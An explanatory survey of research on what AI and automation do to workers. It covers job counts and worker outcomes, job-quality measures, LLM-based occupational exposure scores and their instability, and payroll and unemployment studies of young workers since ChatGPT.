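# Worker-centred studies of AI and automation: what happens to workers, and how researchers find out

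## What job counts measure and what worker-centred research asks

Worker-centred research on artificial intelligence (AI) and automation studies what happens to people when their employer brings in technology that can do part of their job. It covers their earnings, hours, health and pace of work, what work they find if they lose the job, and how much say they have over the technology. Economists, sociologists, health researchers, trade unions and workers themselves all contribute to it, using different methods. The field is small compared with research on how many jobs AI will destroy or create.

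That larger literature is about job counts. A job count is the number of people employed in an occupation, firm or economy, or the change in that number. Job counts matter because losing work harms people. But Cazes wrote in *Measuring and Assessing Job Quality* (2017) that counting jobs gives "only a partial perspective", since people's well-being also depends on how good their jobs are. A worker outcome is what happens to an identifiable person over time, including their earnings, hours, health or next job. Job counts and worker outcomes can change independently of each other.

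### Tasks, jobs, occupations and people

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking a form or lifting a box. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, follows the International Labour Organization in defining a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person does, or is meant to do, for an employer or in self-employment. Under this definition, a vacancy is also a job. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks, such as nurse or claims clerk. A person can hold two jobs at once, change occupation, or spend a year without a job.

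Exposure to AI, job losses and what happens to individual workers are easily confused. An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. To estimate job losses from that score, a researcher has to assume how employers will regroup the remaining tasks, and even then the estimate doesn't show where any particular person ends up. Deranty and Corbin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a review of the social science, complain that much of the literature takes terms like skill, task and job for granted.

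Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, go further and object to treating a job as a list of separate tasks that a machine can take over one at a time. Software may recognise a skin cancer, but a doctor still has to judge which facts about the patient matter, and then talk to the patient. Removing one task changes the others. This seems a good objection to using task lists as forecasts, but a weaker one to using them as rough descriptions of jobs, which research on whole economies probably needs.

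There is also a difference between a stock and a flow. A job count is a stock, like the level of water in a tank. People joining and leaving are flows. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2005), in *The Flow Approach to Labor Markets*, relate the two by an accounting identity that holds for a single workplace or a whole economy:

net change in employment = hires − separations = jobs created − jobs destroyed

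A separation is any end to a person's employment with a firm, whether they quit, retired or lost the job. A firm that hires 30 people and loses 20 grows by 10, and so does a firm that hires 10 and loses nobody. In *Job Flows, Worker Flows, and Churning*, Burgess, Lane and Stevens (2000) use "churning" for an employer's worker flows minus its job flows, which is the hiring and separations beyond what the change in the number of jobs requires.

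### A firm with 100 workers

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's claims office with 100 workers installs AI to sort incoming claims. It dismisses the ten clerks who did the sorting, hires ten other people with different skills, and raises the pace of work for everyone by a quarter. Hourly pay and working hours stay the same.

The job count is still 100. Ten hires minus ten separations is zero, so all 20 movements of people are churning. But ten people have been displaced, meaning they lost their jobs because the employer no longer needs the work they did. The other 90 have harder jobs than before. Researchers call this work intensification, which means more effort, a faster pace or more simultaneous tasks in the same working time. The ten recruits may be better off than they were. In the count, their gain cancels the loss of the ten who left, although these are different people.

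Surveying the office's staff afterwards would not fully fix this, because it would miss the ten people who lost most and include ten who never worked at the old pace.

The count can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose ten clerks retire, the office does not replace them, and nothing else changes. The job count falls by 10%, but no incumbent worker, meaning someone already employed there when the technology arrived, has lost anything. Some younger people may have lost a chance of a job, but nobody can identify them. Or suppose the AI takes over the dullest tenth of everybody's work and the office keeps all 100 people. The count stays flat even though the work has improved.

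### Job quality

Job quality means the features of a job that matter to the worker, including pay, security, hours, pace, safety, autonomy and meaning. Researchers disagree about which features to measure. One established framework comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *Job quality* page still lists the framework's three dimensions: earnings quality, labour market security and the quality of the working environment.

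Earnings quality depends on how hourly pay is spread as well as on its average. Cazes explains that the OECD uses a generalised mean, which comes to this:

earnings quality = (average of wᵃ)^(1/a)

Here w is each worker's hourly wage and a is a number the analyst chooses. The lower a is, the more weight low earners get. For two workers on €10 and €30 an hour, the ordinary average is €20. With a set at −1, which the OECD treats as moderate aversion to inequality, the figure is €15, and with a at −3 it is about €12.40.

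Labour market insecurity is the share of earnings that a worker can expect to lose through unemployment:

insecurity = unemployment risk × (1 − unemployment insurance)

The risk combines the chance of becoming unemployed with how long unemployment is likely to last. The insurance term is the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, multiplied by the share of earnings that the benefits replace. If the risk is 10%, and benefits reach 80% of the unemployed and replace half their pay, the insurance term is 0.4 and the expected loss is 6% of earnings (10% × 0.6).

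The OECD assesses the working environment by measuring job strain, using surveys of job demands and resources. The demands are time pressure and physical health risks. The resources are good relations with colleagues and autonomy with chances to learn. A job counts as strained if it has one demand and no resources, or two demands and at most one resource.

At the claims office, the 90 clerks' hourly pay has not changed. The faster pace adds one demand, time pressure, but a clerk who gets on with her colleagues has one resource to offset it, so she does not count as having job strain, even if the software has also taken away all her say over how she works. The indicators could therefore stay the same for 90 people whose work got harder. A threshold of this kind is better suited to comparing countries than to detecting a change in one office. The insecurity formula also counts time out of work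 but not lower pay in the next job, so a dismissed clerk who starts elsewhere the following week at two-thirds of her old wage has lost almost nothing by this measure.

The OECD accepts workers' reports of their conditions but deliberately leaves pure job satisfaction out of its framework, because governments cannot easily act on it. The framework also has no item for meaning (whether workers find their work worth doing) or voice (the chance to be heard when the employer makes decisions). A translator who moves from translating to correcting machine translations might keep her pay, hours and security but lose the part of the job she cared about.

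The measures also have to vary by country. In many poorer economies few people can afford to be unemployed, so the OECD adds the risk of falling into extremely low pay to its measures, and it uses very long hours as a stand-in for poor working conditions.

### Bargaining power

Bargaining power is workers' ability, alone or together, to influence pay, conditions and how technology is used. It depends on their being able to refuse what an employer wants. A clerk can refuse to work faster if another employer nearby would hire her. An office can refuse by striking, or by invoking a union agreement or a law that requires the employer to consult them first.

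Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) gives an example from the Ford Motor Company. Ford's new moving assembly lines let managers control the pace of work by setting the speed of the chain. Workers disliked this and left in large numbers, since other shops in Detroit paid just as well. By late 1913 the company had to hire 963 people whenever it wanted to add 100. A job count would record the extra 100 but not the 863 departures. A radical union, the Industrial Workers of the World, had also begun organising at the plant. Early in 1914 Ford announced a wage of five dollars a day, up from a standard maximum of $2.34.

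The workers had enough power to win higher pay, but not a slower line. Braverman argues that the higher wage let Ford drive people harder, because they were now anxious to keep their jobs. Ford later called it one of his finest cost-cutting moves. As other carmakers adopted the assembly line, workers who disliked it also had fewer other places to work.

Job quality and bargaining power can likewise vary independently. For example, a considerate employer may offer excellent jobs to workers who could do nothing if the employer changed its mind.

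### Three senses of "worker-centred"

Research can centre on workers by taking them as the unit of analysis, by relying on their judgement, or by having them do the research. A study can do any one of these without the others.

When workers are the unit of analysis, researchers follow people instead of jobs. For example, an economist can trace the ten dismissed clerks through tax records without speaking to any of them. She can learn what they earned in each later year, but not whether they like their new jobs.

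Some studies use workers' own judgements as evidence. Researchers might survey clerks about which tasks they would gladly hand to software, and they need not follow the clerks over time or measure outcomes. Workers know a great deal about their jobs that no record contains, though a clerk can still be wrong about why the office dismissed her colleagues.

When workers are the researchers, they choose the question and gather the evidence. Clerks who track down their insurance company's contract with its software supplier are doing their own research, even though they are studying the company through a document.

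Research on workers can serve managers' interests or workers' own. Braverman was scathing about industrial psychology, which questioned workers at length about their satisfaction because managers wanted less absenteeism and turnover. Other researchers openly state a commitment to workers. Data & Society's *Labor Futures* programme, for example, studies AI's everyday effects on working conditions and power, and holds that workers should take part in decisions on AI policy. Either commitment can shape which questions researchers ask, so it helps to know who commissioned a study as well as how it was done.

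### Older roots

These questions are much older than AI. In 1880 the French journal *La Revue socialiste* printed Marx's *A Workers' Inquiry*, a hundred questions for workers. Marx told them that they "alone can describe with full knowledge" the misfortunes they suffered. He asked whether they knew of people who had lost work to machinery, whether labour had become more or less intense as machinery developed, and whether improvements in production had ever raised wages. In the claims office, those questions would be about the ten, the 90 and the money saved. Marx wrote the questions and the journal was to classify the replies, so workers supplied the evidence but did not do the research, though in 1866 he had proposed inquiries that workers would run, according to Notes From Below's *Introduction* to a collection of these documents. Its editor found no French replies to the 1880 questionnaire,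 but Dutch and Polish ones survive. Later activists developed the questionnaire into workers' inquiry, research in which workers investigate their own conditions, usually to support collective action.

Braverman's book started a more academic tradition, labour process theory, which studies who controls work while people are doing it. Braverman drew three principles from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Managers collect what workers know about the job and turn it into rules. They reserve the planning for themselves, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Then they use their monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step. Taylor spent 26 years on experiments in metal cutting, varying twelve features of the process, and reduced the results to a slide rule. His machinists then had to follow the slide rule instead of their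 own judgement. The result is deskilling, in which the job requires less knowledge and the employer can fill it with someone cheaper. Taylor told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many workers were intelligent enough to develop such a science themselves but lacked the time and money. Workers who want to study AI in their own workplaces face much the same problem.

Braverman's theory has changed a good deal since he published it. Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of an anniversary issue on Braverman, mention the sociologist Michael Burawoy's 1979 criticism that Braverman had concentrated on the objective side of work. They want to keep the theory Marxist and useful to workers' struggles, while others would rather treat it as ordinary social science. They also extend it to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor,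 evaluate, pay or discipline workers. A retrospective, *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024), says the book has been enormously influential but argues that the field has to move forward from it because capital and labour have changed so much. Researchers can ask Braverman's question without sharing his politics: if software plans the work, what is left for the worker to decide? Settling whether AI deskills people takes evidence as well as theory.

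Economists came to the subject by studying job loss. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, observed that freer trade may add jobs overall while some people lose theirs, and that policymakers ought to know what those people lose. They used Pennsylvania's administrative records and defined the loss as the difference between what displaced workers earned and what they could have expected to earn if they had not been displaced. Suppose a clerk earned $30,000 before her dismissal and earns $27,000 five years later. If she had stayed, she could have expected to earn $33,000 by then. Her loss is $6,000 a year, twice the $3,000 fall in her pay. Researchers can use this method without interviewing anyone, but it doesn't show what the workers' new jobs are like.

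Researchers studying the claims office could use many kinds of evidence. Exposure scores would give an early estimate of how much of a clerk's work the software might do. Payroll figures would give the count of 100, and job counts dominate partly because such figures are easy to get. With linked employer-employee data, which are administrative records that connect firms to their workers, researchers could follow the ten dismissed clerks to their next employers. They could run a trial in which some teams got the software before others, collect time diaries and health surveys from the 90, or ask the clerks what they had wanted from AI. They could also observe the office, interview people, or let the clerks run their own inquiry. They would have to study the bargaining between the insurer and its staff to learn who chose the faster pace and who kept the money it saved.

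## Exposure scores: from tasks to numbers of jobs at risk

Many headlines about how many jobs AI puts at risk are based on exposure scores. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The four researchers wanted to know how widely large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect American work. Three of them worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

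### Scoring an occupation

Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists their tasks and working conditions. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from it. For example, one of an online merchant's tasks is emailing customers to confirm a sale and its shipment.

For each task, the question was whether a worker with an LLM could finish it in half the time or less without any loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. Raters could give a task one of three labels:

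- **E0:** an LLM would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1:** an LLM on its own, used through something like ChatGPT, would at least halve the time.
- **E2:** an LLM on its own would not halve the time, but extra software built on top of it could.

To label a task E2, raters had to imagine software that might not exist yet. The researchers admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because it was easy for raters to understand.

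Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time, and their average scores for whole occupations agreed more closely. When the researchers changed GPT-4's prompt slightly, its average score fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

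The labels lead to three scores for each occupation:

alpha = share of tasks labelled E1

beta = share labelled E1 + ½ × share labelled E2

gamma = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound and gamma as an upper bound. (Gamma appears as zeta in the 2023 paper, but as gamma in the released data.) The researchers mostly report beta.

Suppose a claims clerk has 20 tasks. An LLM alone could halve the time for 6 of them, 8 would need added software to get the same saving, and 6 are not exposed. Alpha counts only the first 6, so it is 6/20, or 0.30. Beta adds the 8 software-dependent tasks at half weight, which gives (6 + 4)/20, or 0.50. Gamma counts them in full, which gives 14/20, or 0.70.

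This treats all 20 tasks as equally important. In many of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues give tasks listed as "core" in O*NET twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the six E1 tasks were supplemental and the other 14 were core, the clerk's alpha would drop from 0.30 to 0.18 (6/34).

None of these scores measures time. A clerk might spend three minutes a day on one task and three hours on another. If all 20 tasks took equally long, cutting the time spent on the six E1 tasks by at least half would free at least 15% of her day. An insurer with 100 clerks could use the freed time to dismiss 15 of them, to handle more claims with the same staff, or to let everybody go home earlier. The clerk's score would be the same in all three cases, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately define exposure without separating AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them.

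### From a score to a headline

The researchers matched the scores with government employment figures, giving each worker the score of their occupation. They then chose a threshold and counted the workers whose score was at or above it.

In an imaginary economy of 100 workers, 20 are cleaners with a beta of 0.05, 61 are nurses with 0.20 and 19 are claims clerks with 0.50. In this economy, 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. Eloundou and colleagues reported the same two percentages for the United States, and journalists and policymakers have repeated them since. In the imaginary economy, 61 of the 80 workers who make up the first figure are nurses, who score only 0.20. Because beta counts E2 tasks at half, a worker can also reach the one-tenth threshold with a fifth of their tasks rated E2 and none that an LLM could speed up on its own.

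The choice between alpha, beta and gamma makes a very large difference:

| Score | The claims clerk | Average US occupation, human raters | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.30 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Gamma | 0.70 | 0.46 | 49% |

So the number of heavily exposed workers depends mostly on the weight given to anticipated software. The researchers chose a weight of one half to reflect the extra investment that such software needs, and did not estimate it from data. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index that others can re-estimate and tests how much results depend on this weight. It argues that researchers have to show that an exposure score is valid instead of assuming it.

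### A 2023 model and a list of American tasks

The scores have spread well beyond economics. According to the AI company Cohere (2026), they appear in Senate proposals, and research institutions in several countries have built on them. Three years after the original study, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores*, a critique from Cohere's research group, Cohere Labs, that people now use the scores for questions they were never designed to answer.

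One problem is that the raters had in mind the models of early 2023, which are far less capable than the best current models. A task they labelled E0 might be labelled E1 today, but studies published in 2026 still use the old labels.

Another problem is that O*NET describes American jobs. Researchers elsewhere have to translate US occupational codes into their own, and each translation assumes that jobs with similar names involve similar tasks. Lund and colleagues give the example of a Danish study of chatbots that could cover only the occupations that matched cleanly. The assumption is probably less reliable in countries where much work is informal.

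O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people who label, check or moderate the data used to build and run AI systems. Companies often send this work to poorer countries, so a taxonomy of US jobs would miss many of these workers even if it had a category for them. The contractors who rated tasks for Eloundou and colleagues had done this kind of work themselves, checking model outputs for OpenAI.

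Lund and colleagues also object to treating work as separable tasks. Willems, Hotan and colleagues made a similar objection about doctors, but here it affects the calculation of exposure. Suppose the clerk reads a claim, classifies it, phones the customer and writes a decision. If AI can do every step except the phone call, she still has to read the file before she calls, so the AI saves less work than the score implies. If the three steps AI can do came one after another, the insurer could hand them over together. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Demirer and co-authors in which the order of steps helps determine which jobs change. Two occupations with the same beta could therefore change in quite different ways.

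Even a perfect list of tasks would leave out economic factors. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, points out that exposure measures don't account for wages, the cost of installing the technology, regulation or what firms want to do. An employer may leave a task with a person because the person is cheaper than the technology. If AI lowers costs, customers may buy more, and the employer may need more staff.

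A low score does not guarantee that a job is safe either. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics. Nobody built a robot to repair typewriters, but the mechanics lost their work once offices switched to computers.

### Disagreement between raters and between methods

If the scores are out of date, researchers can run the same test on a newer model, but the results may depend on which model they choose. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three models the same rubric and tasks. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%.

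*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, identifies the new models as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Their estimates of the share of tasks AI could affect in the average job ranged from 14% to 51%. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini rated them much lower.

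These differences affect research on employment. Economists often use exposure scores in a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes change for more exposed and less exposed groups. When Yin and colleagues did this, the size of the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated exposure. Their estimates for counties ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one. Two researchers with the same employment data could therefore disagree about whether AI was doing damage because they used different models' ratings.

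Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach. The approach also makes the scores hard to update. If a newer model gives higher scores, AI may have become more capable or the new model may just rate more generously, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, which rates whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and found much closer agreement between models. Three 2026 models from different developers gave average task scores of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6, and all three sets of ratings correlated at about 0.91 or 0.92 with Eloundou and colleagues' beta. Much of the instability may therefore come from the particular rubric and models that Yin and colleagues used.

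But the correlation with beta dropped to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the comparison left out tasks that each model had screened out as physical, so much of the agreement seems to be about which work is manual. Exposure scores can probably distinguish roofers from bookkeepers, but they are much less reliable for comparing office jobs such as bookkeeper and paralegal.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes giving the rating model external evidence about each task before it rates it. With that evidence, changing the model's randomness setting altered fewer than 1.6% of ratings. Where ratings with and without evidence differed, human annotators and LLM judges preferred the rating made with evidence more than 72% of the time. This is an improvement, though one model's ratings may be consistent and still differ from those of other models.

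Other researchers measure exposure without asking an LLM. The ILO brief describes studies that asked experts to judge whole occupations, and others that compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of tasks. A team led by Felten linked ten AI applications, including translation and image recognition, to the abilities that each occupation requires. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven exposure models of these kinds.

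Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, found that exposure scores mostly disagree with one another. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another, and the median was 7%. Even for the closest pair, which came from the same patent study, the figure was only 49%.

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about who needs help. In the ILO's comparison, Frey and Osborne's pre-ChatGPT estimates of which jobs computers could take over have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so low-paid workers look most exposed. For Eloundou and colleagues' scores, the correlation is +0.42, so better-paid workers look most exposed. The two studies concern different technologies, so their results do not entirely contradict each other. Still, a government that wanted to retrain the workers most exposed to AI would retrain very different people depending on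 which scores it used.

Frank and colleagues also checked the scores against something that had happened to workers. They collected US unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020 and calculated, for each broad occupational group, state and month:

unemployment risk = people receiving unemployment benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

Measuring workers' risk of unemployment shows some of the movement that job counts miss. In Nebraska, for example, employment in computing and mathematical occupations rose while those workers' risk of unemployment also rose. Individual exposure scores predicted this risk poorly, but a combination of scores did much better, explaining a further 18% of the variation after the researchers had allowed for education, skills, season and region.

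Frank and colleagues conclude that each score captures a different aspect of exposure and that nobody should rely on just one, which seems reasonable. But their records end in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the LLM score must be predictive for some reason other than LLMs' effect on jobs, such as what those occupations were already like.

### What reaches the public

TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) reviews 28 widely cited studies of AI and job loss. The group's website, *AI & Jobs*, sorts them by conclusion. Thirteen find that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, 13 find the effect unclear, and two predict that new jobs will make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 studies that find significant displacement used an AI model to decide which tasks AI could do.

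TechEquity is an advocacy group that argues workers should not accept AI job losses as inevitable. It chose studies that journalists and commentators often cite, so its sample reflects public debate more than the research as a whole. It also judges the more uncertain studies to be more rigorous, which may be right but also supports its argument. A tally of 13 against 13 can't show what AI will do to employment.

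The review shows how often a technical estimate turns into a prediction. The original test is also easy to misremember. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric measured whether a person using an LLM could do a task twice as fast, which leaves open whether the employer still needs that person. TechEquity, however, describes task exposure as whether AI could do a task as well as an expert, and the ILO describes the Eloundou test as GPT judging whether it could itself do the task as well as a human in half the time.

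### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

People often defend automation as relief from dull, dirty and dangerous jobs. To see whether AI might provide that relief, Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, examined whether the occupations exposed to AI are the unpleasant ones. The study covered 754 US occupations, which account for 92% of the jobs in the government's detailed employment figures.

Yu used 21 O*NET items on working conditions. Eight concern danger, such as hazardous equipment and infections, and eight concern dirty or uncomfortable surroundings, such as contaminants, noise and extreme temperatures. The five "dull" items are repetitive motions, repeating the same tasks, a pace set by equipment, little freedom to make decisions, and little freedom to set priorities. Yu put the items on a common scale, averaged them within each group and then averaged the three groups into a score,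 with higher scores meaning worse conditions.

Yu then compared these scores with two exposure measures, beta as rated by GPT-4 and the abilities-based measure from Felten's team. Yu compared occupations only within the same broad family, for instance office jobs with other office jobs. The more exposed jobs tend to have better conditions. An occupation one standard deviation higher on beta scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on bad conditions. With the abilities-based measure, the gap was 0.53. About 41 million jobs are in occupations with worse-than-median conditions and low exposure on both measures, including construction labourers, nursing assistants and restaurant cooks.

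Much of this pattern reflects the familiar fact that LLMs are mainly useful for desk work. When Yu adjusted for how much standing, climbing, kneeling and bending each occupation involves, the association with beta shrank from −0.34 to −0.09 among the 736 occupations with complete data. Adjusting also for wages and the preparation a job requires left it at about −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.02), so the data are compatible with no association. The association with the abilities-based measure remained clearer, at −0.19 (−0.32 to −0.05). After these adjustments, exposure accounted for only about 1% of the remaining variation when measured by beta and 2% when measured by abilities.

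The adjustment shows that once a researcher knows how physical a job is, its exposure score adds little information about how bad the job's conditions are. Workers still experience the physical conditions that the adjustment accounts for.

Yu also split the "dull" items into restricted discretion and repetition. In a model without the physical adjustment, higher beta went with more discretion (−0.33 on the scale for restricted discretion), while the link with repetition was weak (−0.10, with an interval that included zero). Workers in exposed occupations therefore tend to have more say over their tasks and, by Braverman's argument about planning and execution, more to lose if software takes over the planning.

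None of this can show whether AI relieves anyone of bad conditions. Yu compared occupation-wide averages at roughly one time and observed no employer introducing AI. A dispatch program might plan a lorry driver's route without making the road any safer, and workers might spend the time a tool saves checking its output. O*NET items also can't show which parts of a job workers want to lose, and some people value outdoor or physical work. To demonstrate relief, a researcher would have to pick a specific condition that workers want changed and measure it before and after a particular system arrives.

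The exposure measures and the working-condition ratings also both draw on O*NET, so the comparison may partly reflect how that database describes jobs.

### Deciding where to look

Eloundou and colleagues stated most of these limits in 2023, so it seems unfair to blame them for every headline that left the limits out. They said that their raters lacked experience of the occupations they were rating, and that GPT-4's answers depended on the wording of the prompt. They did not forecast how quickly employers would adopt LLMs. They also warned that if work doesn't really divide into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

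Many critics of exposure scores still want to use them. Lund and colleagues think the scores can help people decide where to look, and the ILO recommends treating them as early warnings that the content of a job may change, and using them alongside data on what employers are doing. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the American think tank Equitable Growth, is more cautious. It notes that nobody can yet compare the predictions with evidence, so nobody knows whether the current scores are correct.

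The scores seem good enough for broad decisions about what to study. A researcher with money for one survey of how LLMs change people's work would do better to survey claims clerks than roofers, and she could see this from nearly any recent score. Choosing between claims clerks and accountants is harder, because the answer may depend on which model did the rating. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models, which would at least show readers where the models disagree.

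Exposure is only one reason to study a group of workers. Different workers look vulnerable when an index measures their capacity to adapt to job loss, and surveys in which workers rate their own tasks show that they would rather keep some of them. Workers with low exposure scores may also be dealing with other kinds of software. Hotel housekeepers score low on exposure to LLMs, but in some hotels an algorithm already decides which rooms they clean. Yu cites research in which hospitality workers proposed changes to such systems to get a fairer workload and more control.

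## Payroll and employment records: what counting jobs shows and why it dominates

Most studies of whether people have already lost jobs to AI combine an exposure score with employment records. Researchers rank occupations by exposure, split them into five groups (quintiles), and compare how employment in each group has changed, usually since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If employment in the most exposed group has fallen relative to the others, AI may be the reason.

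Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. A review from Brookings, an American think tank, mentions over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Any of these could have affected employment after 2022, which is why much of the argument between researchers is about ruling them out.

### Young workers on American payrolls

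*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most widely discussed study of this kind, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The researchers first published results in August 2025 and have since extended them to June 2026. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, all at firms that appear in the records throughout. They ranked occupations mainly by GPT-4's beta ratings.

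They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares these changes:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19%

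Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't measure the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 1.9%. Employers weren't dismissing more young people. Separation rates fell for young workers in both the most and least exposed jobs, and fell at least as much in the most exposed. A gap in hiring opened between the two groups after 2022. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired, so payroll records don't include them.

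Base pay changed much less than employment. Average pay can be misleading because a firm that hires fewer juniors is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with one firm and at new recruits. Real pay grew somewhat more slowly for stayers in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay was not obviously related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations.

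The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of the youngest workers fell where users handed over tasks more often, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how often they did so. They found no similar decline where people mostly worked with Claude.

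They also compared the most and least exposed quintiles while adjusting for other differences between occupations. These estimates use firms with records back to 2018:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
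| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. If graduates' prospects worsened for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimates are better. But generative AI is good at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without it as the two ends of a range.

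The gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is also much larger in ADP's records than in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the survey, where the interval included zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where changes to the survey's weights may explain part of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at smaller firms.

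The 19% figure seems a fair description of what happened at the firms in this sample, but a poor estimate for the whole American economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

### Before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the wrong date to build a study around. They used US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 and the measure of unemployment risk that Frank, Ahn and Moro had applied to earlier years. Workers in exposed fields such as computing are normally much less likely to claim benefits than workers in construction. That advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before the release. Risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the release.

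The US Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed the effect of interest rates to differ with exposure, exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. When they left interest rates out, exposure after the launch appeared to have a large and highly significant effect. A researcher who ignored interest rates could therefore mistake their effect for ChatGPT's.

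New graduates often cannot claim benefits, so the team also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and this shortfall also began before ChatGPT. They were underrepresented in well-paid jobs too, which suggests that the job market was bad for graduates in general.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, and that the gap among young workers kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. The adjustment is the weaker answer because its sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. They also found that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. By their calculation, the end of that boom accounts for about 13 of the 30 percentage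 points that the most exposed occupations have lost since mid-2020 relative to the least exposed.

Both studies could be right about what they measured. People usually have to lose a job before they can claim unemployment insurance, so if employers stop recruiting 23-year-olds, claims may hardly change. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that with further controls the decline among young workers doesn't become notable until 2024. It seems reasonable to conclude, as the review does, that something other than AI probably caused the early decline and that AI is a more plausible cause of the later one.

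### Unemployment and movement between jobs

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (2025), published by the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, found less cause for alarm. In the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, unemployment had risen less for the most exposed workers than for the least exposed. According to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, three of the five exposure measures they tried showed no detectable difference between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a small one of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

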